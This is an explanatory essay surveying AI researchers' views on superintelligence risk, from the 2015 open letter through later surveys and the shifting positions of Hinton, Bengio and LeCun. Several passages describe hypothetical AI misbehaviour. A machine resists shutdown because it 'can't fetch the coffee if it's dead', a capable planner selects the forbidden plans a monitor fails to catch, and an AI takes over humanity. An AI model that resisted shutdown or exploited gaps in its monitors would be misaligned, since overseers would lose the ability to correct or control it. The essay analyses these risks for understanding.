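| Researcher | 1. Research now on making AI do what people want | 2. Human-level AI within decades | 3. Superintelligence could follow | 4. Catastrophe without malice | 5. Technical work on the danger now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Opposed forced obedience | Yes, 50% by 2040 | Yes | Mainly if people try to enslave AIs | No, wanted social and legal mechanisms |
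| McAllester | Yes | Possible, but no date | Yes | Yes, at later stages | Some now, more once early AGI exists |
| Schmidhuber | Unclear | Yes | Yes, perhaps within days | Possible, but he was hopeful | Doubted that it could give a guarantee |
| Hutter | Not stated | Plausible | Yes, but perhaps no explosion | Yes, in an outward explosion | Not stated |
| Omohundro | Yes | Perhaps soon, but no date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
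| Davison | Not stated | Yes, perhaps 20–30 years | Yes | Hinted at most | Wanted public discussion |

### Whether sceptics and worriers really agreed

Alexander feared that his list would suggest a feud between believers and sceptics, and argued that the two groups hardly disagreed. In his view, the sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was far off and that demands to ban AI research were idiotic, and the leading worriers agreed. Both groups also thought that a couple of bright people should start preliminary work.

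He supported this with two quotations. Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, said that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, people needed to think about it and "design precautionary measures". Horvitz told the American broadcaster NPR that the stakes justified some effort even if the chance was small. Both statements support a modest version of claim 5.

Other quotations in the article count against Alexander. LeCun also said that the singularity was "so far out that we can write science fiction about it". An unnamed expert rejected claim 4, saying that superintelligence was not a big risk because smart computers would not create their own goals. Alexander answered that anyone who had read Bostrom knew this was exactly the problem. Perhaps the expert had misunderstood Bostrom, but that does not show that the expert agreed with him.

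Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*, gives another example. Brown University researcher Michael Littman said that predictions of computers suddenly waking up and turning on people were "simply not realistic". Russell could have agreed, because his argument requires neither consciousness nor hostility. But Littman was responding to an article's question about what AI researchers thought of the risks, and nothing in his answer suggests that he took Russell's argument seriously.

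Alexander conceded near the end that there were "very serious differences of opinion in how quickly we need to act". He thought they mostly depended on whether AI might improve too suddenly for people to prepare later. He then wrote a follow-up that set out the case for safety work in numbered premises, which *SSC discussion* reproduces. LeCun could want precautions without believing one of these premises, that AI far above human level would eventually overpower humanity so completely that our existence would depend on its goals.

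FLI endorsed the article on 24 May with a more modest summary. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, concluded that researchers agreed "that hype is bad and research into potential risks is good". Her conclusion is easier to defend, but it doesn't describe everyone on Alexander's list. Schmidhuber thought attempts to guarantee friendly AI were doomed, and Sutton thought attempts to keep AI obedient would backfire. LeCun, the sceptic, was closer to Russell than either of them was on whether to design precautions in advance.

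## Signatories who wanted robust AI and rejected fears of superintelligence

Yann LeCun, Oren Etzioni, Tom Dietterich, Eric Horvitz, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton all signed the open letter, and FLI lists them among its prominent signers. They accepted claim 1, that research on making AI do what people want is worth doing now. Around the same time, most of them publicly played down the fear of superintelligence. Some said that human-level AI was remote or that machines would not want to dominate anyone. Others trusted engineers to keep control or thought other harms were more urgent.

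In Russell's argument, a very capable machine causes a catastrophe because people specified its objective badly. The machine is not hostile and does not invent its own goals, so these reasons do not rebut the argument if they only rule out hateful robots.

### How far away it seemed

Bengio mainly argued that superintelligence was far off. Early in 2015 he answered questions for Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015), whose writer wanted to counter what he saw as growing hysteria. The magazine highlighted a remark, probably Bengio's, that the speaker would be "baffled" if anyone could soon build a machine as intelligent as a mouse, and that the field was far from even that. In 2012 Bengio had called a mouse's brain infinitely more intelligent than any algorithm, adding, "But ask me again in 10 years," according to University Affairs' *‘We haven’t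 yet had an AI Hiroshima’* (2024).

He gave a fuller explanation a year later in an interview with MIT Technology Review, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (Knight, 2016). Asked about machines that improve themselves until nobody can control them, he said that machine learning was a slow, painstaking process of absorbing millions of examples, and that machines improved only in very specialised ways. He named two big unsolved problems, which were unsupervised learning, in which a machine learns without people labelling its data, and understanding language. His proposed test for understanding language was whether a machine could read a paragraph and give reasonable answers to any question about it, and he thought the field was still far from passing.

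At a Royal Society conference in London in 2015, Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070", according to a New Yorker passage quoted in New Savanna's *Horikoshi among us today* (2015). On a panel at Shanahan's NIPS symposium in December 2015, LeCun declined to discuss human-level intelligence because he did not know what the term meant. He also thought that the field might soon meet an obstacle that would take years or decades to overcome, according to *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015).

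Etzioni was more open to being wrong. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), he said that nobody responsible expected anything like AI within five to ten years, but that most computer scientists would see no reason it shouldn't happen in a million years. He conceded that the field would one day have to face Bostrom's questions, said the dispute was largely about time scale, and asked to see evidence.

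If superintelligence is far off, that is a reason to doubt claim 2, and perhaps to postpone the work in claim 5. It doesn't weaken claim 4, because Russell's argument is about what would happen if a sufficiently capable machine existed. Some of the people LeCun disagreed with shared his timeline. When he wrote in February 2016 that any danger was at least a few decades away, Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI, replied that he and Bostrom had been saying the same thing all along, and complained that LeCun had phrased this as a disagreement (Muehlhauser 2016, *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*).

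Postponing the work also requires confidence in the date, not just a best guess. Suppose the necessary safety research would take 40 years. Someone who is sure that human-level AI will arrive in 2070 can wait until 2030 to begin. But if they think 2070 is only the most likely date and see a one in four chance of arrival by 2045, waiting until 2030 means a one in four chance of finishing at least 25 years too late.

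Recent evidence weighed against such confidence. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, predicted that getting machines to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, lasting at least 20 years. A month later Google announced a network that produced captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told The New Yorker that the network only associated objects with words and did not understand what it saw. Even if he was right, his forecast suggests he had not expected such captions so soon.

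Legg sat on the same NIPS panel as LeCun and argued for early technical, legal and social preparation. He called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". He was more guarded than in his 2011 interview, but this is one of his few public statements from 2015 that come close to claim 5.

### Intelligence without ambition

Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, had a second objection that does not depend on dates. He made it in an essay that the Allen Institute for AI's *Oren Etzioni* lists as published in the online magazine Backchannel on 9 December 2014, a month before the letter came out. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* quotes him as saying that the popular dystopian vision is wrong because "it equates intelligence with autonomy". He argued that people assume a smart computer will create its own goals and have its own will,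 but that intelligence and free will are entirely different things.

In a 2017 lecture, Etzioni called AlphaGo a savant, intelligent in a narrow sense but not autonomous. The program could not explain its moves and did not know that it had won.

"Autonomy" can mean the ability to choose one's own goals or the ability to pursue a given goal for a long time without asking anyone. Etzioni was right that intelligence does not bring the first, but Russell's argument requires only the second, along with a mistake in the goal. AlphaGo, for example, did not choose the goal of winning at Go, but it pursued that goal relentlessly within the game.

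Etzioni's distinction still matters, because a system that only answers questions has far fewer ways to do harm than one that acts. Whether that protection lasts depends on what people choose to build. Ramez Naam, who wrote the Marginal Revolution post, argued that nobody would want a self-driving car with opinions of its own that might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. That's a good reason to expect little demand for machines that choose their own goals. But people want self-driving cars because they drive without supervision, so there is a large market for machines that act on their own towards goals people give them.

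At NIPS, LeCun said that people do bad things to each other because basic instincts drive them, and that AI would lack those drives. He could think of no reason to build a preservation instinct into a machine. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (LeCun, 2019) later argued that AI never had to evolve and so never acquired the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate.

This is a strong reply to films in which robots resent their makers, but a weak one to Russell's shutdown argument, in which the machine has a reason to keep running even without a self-preservation instinct. Parlons Futur quotes his example of a robot that is told to fetch the coffee and "can't fetch the coffee if it's dead".

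LeCun could answer that a reason is not always strong enough to matter. A coffee robot that also loses points for pushing people aside may score higher by letting them reach the switch. But then the safety depends on the penalty, which someone has to think of and set high enough. LeCun and his co-author, the neuroscientist Tony Zador, wrote that intelligence supplies the means to a goal and not the goal itself, in a passage quoted in Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world*. Bostrom would agree. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, it won't by itself make a machine either power-hungry or kind.

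### Trusting the engineers

When Popular Science asked LeCun in early 2015 about runaway AI, he mentioned people who wondered what would stop a benevolent superintelligence from reprogramming itself and removing its safeguards. He said most of them were not AI researchers or even computer scientists. That was probably true, but it did not answer their question. The document attached to the letter he had signed described a technical version of that question as an open problem.

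LeCun addressed fears of an AI takeover in a February 2016 Facebook post that he labelled as not really serious. Muehlhauser took the label to apply to the joke at the end, about building a specialised AI to destroy the evil one. More seriously, LeCun argued that a takeover would require "a conjunction of many stupid engineering mistakes" and no regard for safety. He compared it to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody could turn off.

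The strength of this argument depends on whether the mistakes are independent. Suppose a disaster requires five mistakes, each of which occurs in 8% of projects. If they are independent, all five occur in about one project in 300,000. But a team that skips one precaution because it is in a hurry will often skip the others too. If all the mistakes occur in the most careless tenth of projects, where each has an 80% chance, all five occur in about one project in 30, even though each mistake still occurs in 8% of projects overall.

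Russell would also deny that it takes five, because he argues that one wrong objective gives the machine a reason to disable its own brakes, however carefully the engineers installed them. Muehlhauser complained that LeCun kept describing a "malevolent" machine when nobody Muehlhauser knew was worried about malevolence. So LeCun's post is mostly a response to the popular image of a malevolent machine. On the real dispute, he expects competent engineers to notice a dangerous objective before it matters, but that expectation fails if some faults stay hidden until the machine is powerful.

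### The five nearer risks

Dietterich and Horvitz gave the fullest explanation of what they wanted researchers to do instead. Dietterich was president of AAAI in 2015, and Horvitz was the former president who had convened the Asilomar panel. They published a first version of their views, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, on 26 January 2015, about two weeks after the letter became public. It was reported as playing down the danger, and they wrote that AI doomsday scenarios belonged "more in the realm of science fiction".

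That phrase is missing from the longer version they published in October, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. There they judged the risk of losing control of machine intelligence to be "very small and far in the future", but wrote that computer scientists must continue to investigate it. They thought it more important to work on five nearer risks:

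1. Bugs. AI software has programming errors like any other, and it is hard to guarantee that a system built by machine learning will behave properly in a situation nobody foresaw.
2. Cyberattacks. An attacker could change a system's behaviour by tampering with its training data or with the preferences encoded in it.
3. The "Sorcerer's Apprentice". A passenger tells a self-driving car to reach the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 miles an hour.
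4. Shared autonomy. A pilot who has to take over suddenly from an autopilot may not understand what the plane is doing.
5. Effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

In a Communications of the ACM video that went with the article, Dietterich said that a system that recommends treatments has to be prepared for a patient with a new disease. He called robustness to such "unknown unknowns" the big challenge.

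Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz doubted an intelligence explosion for a technical reason. They wrote that a machine redesigning itself into ever more intelligent versions "runs counter to our current understandings" of how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning. Some problems become harder very quickly as they grow. If a planning problem with $n$ parts takes $2^n$ steps, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because $2^{10}$ is about 1,000. On such problems, self-improvement brings diminishing returns.

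This is a better argument than most in the press, because it is about the mechanism in claim 3. But people face the same mathematical limits, and nobody has shown that human ability is close to those limits. Dietterich and Horvitz themselves allowed that self-improvement might still produce "significant jumps in competencies".

Their third risk is also hard to reconcile with their ranking. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence retell the Sorcerer's Apprentice, with people failing to instruct a machine correctly. This is Russell's argument applied to a single car. So they accepted the argument from misspecified objectives for ordinary systems and doubted only that anyone would build a machine capable enough to make such errors catastrophic. They also thought a system could be dangerous without being very intelligent, since a fairly simple one that controlled weapons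 or financial markets could do a lot of harm if nobody supervised it.

Bengio and Hinton worried about other near-term harms. Bengio told Knight that people should certainly discuss the eventual consequences of AI, but that he was more concerned about military uses, manipulative advertising and job losses. Hinton answered questions on Reddit in November 2014, according to KDnuggets' *Geoff Hinton AMA* (2014). In a reply about abuses of machine learning, included in *Geoffrey Hinton AMA* (2016), he said that "the key is ethical deployment". He was happy to work for Google but not to take money from the US defence department.

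Other urgent harms are a reason to spend less on the risks of superintelligence this year, but they don't reduce those risks, and some of the same research may address both. Bostrom told The New Yorker that he feared the new interest in privacy, unemployment and driverless cars would "swallow up" longer-term concerns, but he acknowledged that it might help to treat them all as parts of one continuum.

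### Methods that may not scale

A person can want robust AI and dismiss fears of superintelligence without contradiction, as Dr Lind did. All five risks that Dietterich and Horvitz listed would be worth reducing even if AI never improved again.

The signatories' position is harder to defend if they expect the same methods to work on much more capable machines. One method in the October article is a monitor, a second process that watches a system's actions, checks that they fit the designer's intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm if they don't. Suppose a machine has 10,000 possible plans, of which people would forbid 1,000, and the monitor catches 99% of the forbidden ones. A machine that picks plans at random will pick a forbidden plan that the monitor misses about once in 1,000 attempts.

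Now suppose a more capable machine can score all 10,000 plans, and the forbidden ones score highest because they cut corners. About ten of the forbidden plans will get past the monitor. If the machine runs the highest-scoring plan that passes, it will almost always run a forbidden one. The monitor is as accurate as before, but the machine now searches thoroughly enough to find the monitor's mistakes. Engineers who had tested the monitor only on the weaker machine would have no warning of this.

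Dietterich and Horvitz wanted a system to consider whether most people would judge a requested behaviour "normal" or "reasonable", and to stop and ask when unsure. This works well for driving to an airport, since everyone knows roughly how fast a car should go, but less well for a new kind of plan, because people have no settled view of what is normal and may approve something they do not understand. Still, a machine that stops to ask is close to what Russell was proposing, so the three were closer on methods than their public reputations suggested.

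A sceptic can reply that engineers will improve their methods as machines improve. Conn, writing for FLI, reported that the speakers at NIPS agreed that progress would be incremental. Finale Doshi-Velez of Harvard pointed out that for now people could reprogram a machine if they disliked its results. The sceptics' position therefore depends as much on progress being gradual and faults being visible as on superintelligence being far off.

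### Hinton and the hopeless camp

Hinton fits this group less well than the others because he was never reassuring. At the Royal Society, an audience member told Bostrom that people would have to work with AI, or for it, and could not necessarily contain it. Bostrom answered that people tended to fall into two camps, one that thought controlling AI was probably hopeless and one that thought it would be easy. He said both views implied that nobody needed to make an effort now. Later that day, Hinton told Bostrom, "I am in the camp that is hopeless."

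Bostrom asked Hinton whether he meant that AI would not be a cause for good, and Hinton expressed a fear of misuse, replying that political systems would use it to terrorise people. But when the magazine's reporter asked him afterwards whether people could control an AI, he answered that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones, with babies and their mothers as an exception. So in 2015 Hinton took something like claim 4 seriously. He mainly doubted claim 2, and with a date of 2070 he could treat the problem as somebody else's. Asked why he did the research at all, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

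Matuschak records in *Many eminent AI scientists fear (various kinds of) AI risk* that Geoffrey Hinton left Google in spring 2023 so that he could speak openly about the risks. According to the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, his main reason was that the kind of digital intelligence behind ChatGPT might have an unexpected advantage over human intelligence.

The advantage comes partly from copying. If a thousand copies of a neural network are each trained on a different book, combining the changes to their connections lets every copy benefit from all thousand books. People cannot do this, because no two brains are wired alike and a teacher has to put what she knows into sentences.

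In 2014 Hinton told Reddit users that the brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses and a life lasts about $10^9$ seconds, which is 100,000 synapses for every second of experience. He took this as a clue to how machines ought to learn. By 2023 he was struck that language models with perhaps a hundredth as many connections held far more general knowledge than any person. He had spent decades assuming that making networks more like brains would make them better, and now suspected that the networks' way of learning might already be better than the brain's in some respects.

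None of this shows that such machines would have harmful goals. Hinton's argument on that point, which is close to Russell's, is that a machine with almost any goal would find more control useful. The main change was in his estimate of the time left, which fell from at least 55 years to between five and 20. In August 2025 he suggested giving machines something like a maternal instinct, so that they would care about people despite being more intelligent. The proposal was based on the exception he had mentioned ten years earlier.

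### Bengio's two missing pieces

Bengio was still sceptical shortly before he signed FLI's letter calling for a pause. In his essay *Superintelligence*, which cites an article from January 2022, he wrote that the best AI researchers could not seriously predict when machines would overtake the brain, except as part of a science fiction film. When he explained in April 2023 why he had signed, he cited an "unexpected acceleration" and said that his opinion had changed and that he probably would not have signed a year earlier.

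His 2016 interview helps explain the change. One of the two big problems he named there, unsupervised learning, is very close to how language models learn, since they predict the next word in unlabelled text. By 2023 those models could also give reasonable answers to most questions about a paragraph, which had been his test for understanding language. Much of what he had said was missing had arrived within about seven years, which gave him good reason to revise his forecast. He had also said that deep learning would need reasoning, and that was less complete in 2023.

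Bengio kept his earlier worries when he began to worry about loss of control. University Affairs lists disinformation, fraud, surveillance and loss of control among the dangers he was warning about in 2024. In May 2023 he described a "rogue AI" as an autonomous system whose behaviour could be catastrophic for a large share of humanity and might endanger the species. He and Hinton signed the extinction statement that month and the call to prohibit superintelligence in October 2025.

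In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals in the world. Etzioni had made the same distinction between intelligence and autonomy, but he treated it as a reason not to worry. Bengio thought someone would have to design the separation deliberately while most of the industry was building systems that act.

### Why LeCun stayed where he was

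LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and he saw the same progress in AI. In 2017 he was still saying that machines were decades from matching human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017). In June 2023 he told reporters there was "no question" that AI would surpass human intelligence, but that researchers still lacked essential concepts (21st Century Chronicle). He expected this to take years, if not decades, and thought people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines (Tech Newsday, 2023).

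He therefore accepted claim 3 and disagreed with the other two, partly over dates and partly over control. He also repeated his old point that people terrified of AGI rarely build AI models. That was a fair description of the public debate in 2015, but by 2023 Hinton and Bengio were obvious exceptions.

That June, he compared human-level AI to jet engines. Asking how to make it safe, he said, was like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Legg had raised the same chicken-and-egg problem in 2011. Engineers later made turbojets extremely reliable, but they learned a great deal from jet engines that failed. The comparison assumes that people will also survive AI accidents and be able to study them.

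LeCun's view of chatbots has hardly changed. In September 2026 he called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He prefers what he calls objective-driven AI, systems that remember, reason and plan to meet objectives within guardrails, with both set by people. He thinks such systems would be safe because they could only pursue those objectives within those guardrails.

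If LeCun is right about how AI will develop, future machines will resemble the ones in Russell's argument more than today's chatbots do, because they will plan by searching for the best way to achieve a stated goal. Safety will then depend on whether engineers can specify the goal and the guardrails well enough, or notice in time that they haven't. LeCun expects them to manage this as they have with other machines, but Hinton and Bengio no longer want to rely on that.

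## How far these researchers stood from their peers

LeCun and Etzioni rejected fears of superintelligence but signed a letter calling for research. Andrew Ng was more dismissive. He had taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google, and by 2015 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In his best-known remark, from Splinter's February 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Overpopulation might be a serious problem there once people had colonised the planet, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years.

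Ng gave a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was distant. Translation programs had been trained on nearly every text that existed in both English and Chinese, yet they translated far worse than people who had read a tiny fraction of that. He concluded that people learn in a very different way and that human-level AI would need new algorithms. He was right about the programs, but a machine that learns inefficiently can still reach human level with enough data and computing power. Later language models translate very well, though they are still trained on vastly more text than any person reads.

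Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars is mainly a claim that early work would be useless, which is a serious objection to claim 5. But overpopulation on Mars would build up slowly and visibly, so settlers would have generations to respond. Ng assumed that there would be as much warning before superintelligence, which Russell and Bostrom did not accept. He also spoke of software turning "evil", which Russell's argument does not require.

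Ng repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), he said he did not object to people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it". He had served on an earlier committee on the subject, the AAAI panel of 2008–09.

It is unclear whether Ng signed the open letter. He could have signed it without contradicting himself, since the attached priorities document begins with the economic effects of AI, which did worry him. InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reported that he considered widespread unemployment the worst case.

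Michael Littman of Brown University was just as blunt, saying that a world in which superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people "is purely science fiction" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*). He argued that an intelligence explosion would run into the limits of Moore's law (the steady growth in computing power) and the difficulty of the computational problems involved in human intelligence.

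Quotations like these show that some researchers dismissed the danger, and Scott Alexander's list showed that others did not, but neither shows what proportion held each view. Katja Grace, who ran the forecasting project AI Impacts, made this point about collections of worried quotations in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (2017). She argued that they show worry is no longer a fringe view, but mean little unless one knows how many prominent researchers there are in total. Several people had tried to measure the proportion by asking researchers directly.

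### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The forecasts by the most-cited AI scientists that MIRI cited in 2014 came from a survey by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. As they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they questioned four groups between late 2012 and mid-2013, before Bostrom's book came out. Two groups had attended conferences, one on the philosophy and theory of AI and the other on AGI and its risks. The third was the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the fourth was the 100 most-cited living authors in AI.

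Müller and Bostrom asked respondents for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence would exist, assuming nothing seriously disrupted science. They defined it as machine intelligence able to do most human professions. Respondents then assumed that it would exist at some point and estimated how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years and within 30 years of its arrival. Finally, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

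| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 more years | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
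| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom reported that experts saw about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. That figure covers the whole sample, but about two thirds of the replies came from people at the two conferences, which Müller or Bostrom had helped to organise or host. Among the most-cited authors, the figure was 21%. Their answers are a much better guide to what eminent researchers thought, although only 29 of them replied.

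The 8% for existential catastrophe is a mean of 29 answers, so it could come from a few very worried people. One person moving from 0% to 100% would raise it by more than three points. Worry about bad outcomes in general was more widespread. Dafoe and Russell report in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that more than half of these respondents gave at least a 15% chance to the two bad categories combined. That is at least 15 of the 100 most-cited AI authors, even if nobody who did not reply agreed.

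People who think the subject is silly may be less likely to fill in a questionnaire about it, especially when the covering letter mentions a forthcoming book called *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". To check whether sceptics were less likely to reply, Müller and Bostrom picked 17 of the most-cited authors who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Two answered, and both expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than the group's average. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that sceptics had stayed away, but the check is very weak evidence because the other 15 still had not replied after several requests.

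Respondents could tick "never" if they thought a given probability would never be reached, and Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of the averages. This matters most for the 90% date, for which 28 people ticked "never".

In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called it "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". So a large minority of respondents expressed this worry 40 years before it became a public controversy.

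At a 2006 conference marking the field's 50th anniversary, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never. The question set a higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's did, and it was asked before deep learning's successes. Legg had by then been predicting human-level AI in 2025 for several years, which put his view very far from that of most respondents.

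### The dispute over Etzioni's poll

Etzioni thought Bostrom had surveyed the wrong people. In March 2016, AAAI sent an anonymous poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it has honoured for significant contributions, usually over at least ten years. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the single question, which quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we will achieve" it.

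Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so on his reading 92.5% of respondents saw nothing to worry about in the foreseeable future. He published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. By 2019 the article had a milder headline.

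Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll, so Etzioni counted him among the unworried. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied that Etzioni had asked for a date, not about a threat, and had reached his conclusion by assuming that a distant danger is no danger. They pointed out that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change.

They also argued that the poll was consistent with the survey Etzioni was attacking. The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's sample gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2050, and superintelligence a 50% chance within another 30 years. Someone with those views in 2016 would naturally choose "more than 25 years" for superintelligence, which meant after 2041. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that a more detailed comparison by Dafoe and Russell had also found the two sets of results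 to be similar.

Dafoe and Russell were right on the main point, that Etzioni's data cannot show what the Fellows thought about danger. Russell's own answer is a clear counterexample to Etzioni's reading. They were less convincing when they called the results "entirely consistent" with Müller and Bostrom's. A quarter of the Fellows said superintelligence would never come, while only two people in Müller and Bostrom's survey said that high-level machine intelligence would never reach even a 10% chance of existing. Superintelligence is a more demanding target, which explains some of the gap, but the Fellows may also have been more sceptical than Müller and Bostrom's respondents.

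They also remarked that Etzioni could just as easily have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable. This was a fair way to mock the headline, but it would have been a poor reading of the poll, which had no option for Fellows who thought superintelligence was possible but unlikely. They might have chosen "more than 25 years" as the closest answer.

Etzioni's article also repeated a complaint that pessimists forget the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell answered that an engineer who studies meltdowns has not forgotten that nuclear power produces cheap electricity.

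Etzioni's response, dated 2 November, was friendly. He apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said he had already apologised to Bostrom by email. He did not answer the objection that his question was only about dates, and repeated that his article had "offered unique data". He had told Inverse that it was reasonable to think about malevolent AI on a scale of 50 or 100 years or more. So he and Russell largely agreed on how far away superintelligence was but disagreed about whether anyone needed to prepare for it yet.

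### Machine-learning authors in 2016

The survey most relevant to machine learning also took place in 2016. Grace and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had presented papers in 2015 at NIPS and ICML, the field's two main conferences, and 352 (about 22%) replied. Unlike Etzioni, they asked separately about when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be.

The survey's date estimates depended heavily on how the question was worded. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2062. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which is nearly the same question, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2139. This 77-year difference is more than three times the gap between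 Legg's 2028 and the most-cited authors' 2050. Legg's date was certainly early, but nobody can say exactly how early, because his peers had no settled opinion to compare it with. Some respondents were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it at most a 20% chance by 2100.

The median respondent gave a 10% chance that the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be bad, and a further 5% chance that they would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The 5% is close to the 8% from the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, although the 8% was a mean, which a few very worried people can pull up.

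Grace and colleagues also showed respondents a short statement of Russell's argument from misspecified objectives and asked whether it pointed to an important problem. Eleven per cent said it was not a real problem and 19% said it was not an important one. Another 31% called it moderately important, 34% important, and 5% among the most important problems in the field. So about 70% of respondents accepted at least part of the argument. The share among all the authors contacted could be much lower, falling to about 15% if every author who did not reply would have rejected the argument.

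Respondents answered very differently when asked how valuable it would be to work on Russell's problem now, compared with other problems in the field. Twenty-two per cent said much less valuable, 41% less valuable and 28% equally valuable, while about 8% thought it more valuable. This is the clearest evidence of where the endorsers differed from their peers. Many researchers would accept a version of claim 4 when shown the argument, but few thought it called for urgent work.

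Yet 47% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and only 11% wanted a lower one. Some of the 47% may have been thinking of robustness research rather than superintelligence. Others may have felt as Ng did about committees and been happy for somebody else to do the work.

Among respondents, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably correct and 50% thought it was probably wrong. But when Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that machines would go from human level to vastly better within two years, the median answer was only 10%. Respondents seem to have found the argument more plausible than the prediction that such a rapid jump would happen.

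Grace (2017) reported the answers to another question, about how far public concern about AI came from misunderstanding the research. Most of the 118 respondents thought it largely did. Many explained that current systems could handle only narrow, well-specified problems and that general AI was extremely distant. Grace took this as a reason to expect AGI later than she had. She also suspected that some respondents had misdiagnosed the disagreement. AI researchers often assume that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so when they meet a worried person, they think the person expects dangerous AI soon, as Etzioni did with Russell.

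### The same questions to Legg and to others

Müller and Bostrom's respondents were mostly anonymous, so their survey cannot show how a named endorser differed from a named colleague. Alexander Kruel's interviews can, though less systematically. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the last of them to 2013. Kruel put very similar questions to Legg and to these five academics:

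| Expert | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level AI | Chance of human extinction from badly done AI | Massively superhuman within five years of human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2018, 2028, 2050 | Perhaps 5%, perhaps 50%, within a year of human-level AI | Did not know |
| Nils Nilsson, Stanford | 2030, 2050, 2100 | 0.01% this century | 90% |
| Michael Littman | 2050, 2062, 2112 | Essentially zero | 1% |
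| David Plaisted, North Carolina | No idea | No figure, but thought nuclear or biological weapons more dangerous | "A far out possibility" |
| Peter Bentley, University College London | Rejected the term "human-level" | Extremely unlikely, except through stupid AI | "It won't happen" |
| Hector Levesque | No idea | Low | Good |

Nilsson, one of the founders of the field, is the most instructive comparison. His 50% date is 22 years later than Legg's, but even the bottom of Legg's range for extinction is 500 times Nilsson's figure. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Legg was estimating the risk if someone built the AI badly, while Nilsson may have been estimating it for the century as a whole. But Nilsson did expect superintelligence. He gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and, once it arrived, a 90% chance of becoming massively superhuman within five years.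 Together these imply roughly an 80% chance of superintelligence, so he gave it only about one chance in 8,000 of wiping people out. He accepted claims 2 and 3 and almost completely rejected claim 4.

Nilsson told Kruel that work on making AI friendly should start at once with a little more money and grow as AGI came closer. Legg, who was far more worried, wanted much more money from the start, though he doubted that money alone would help much.

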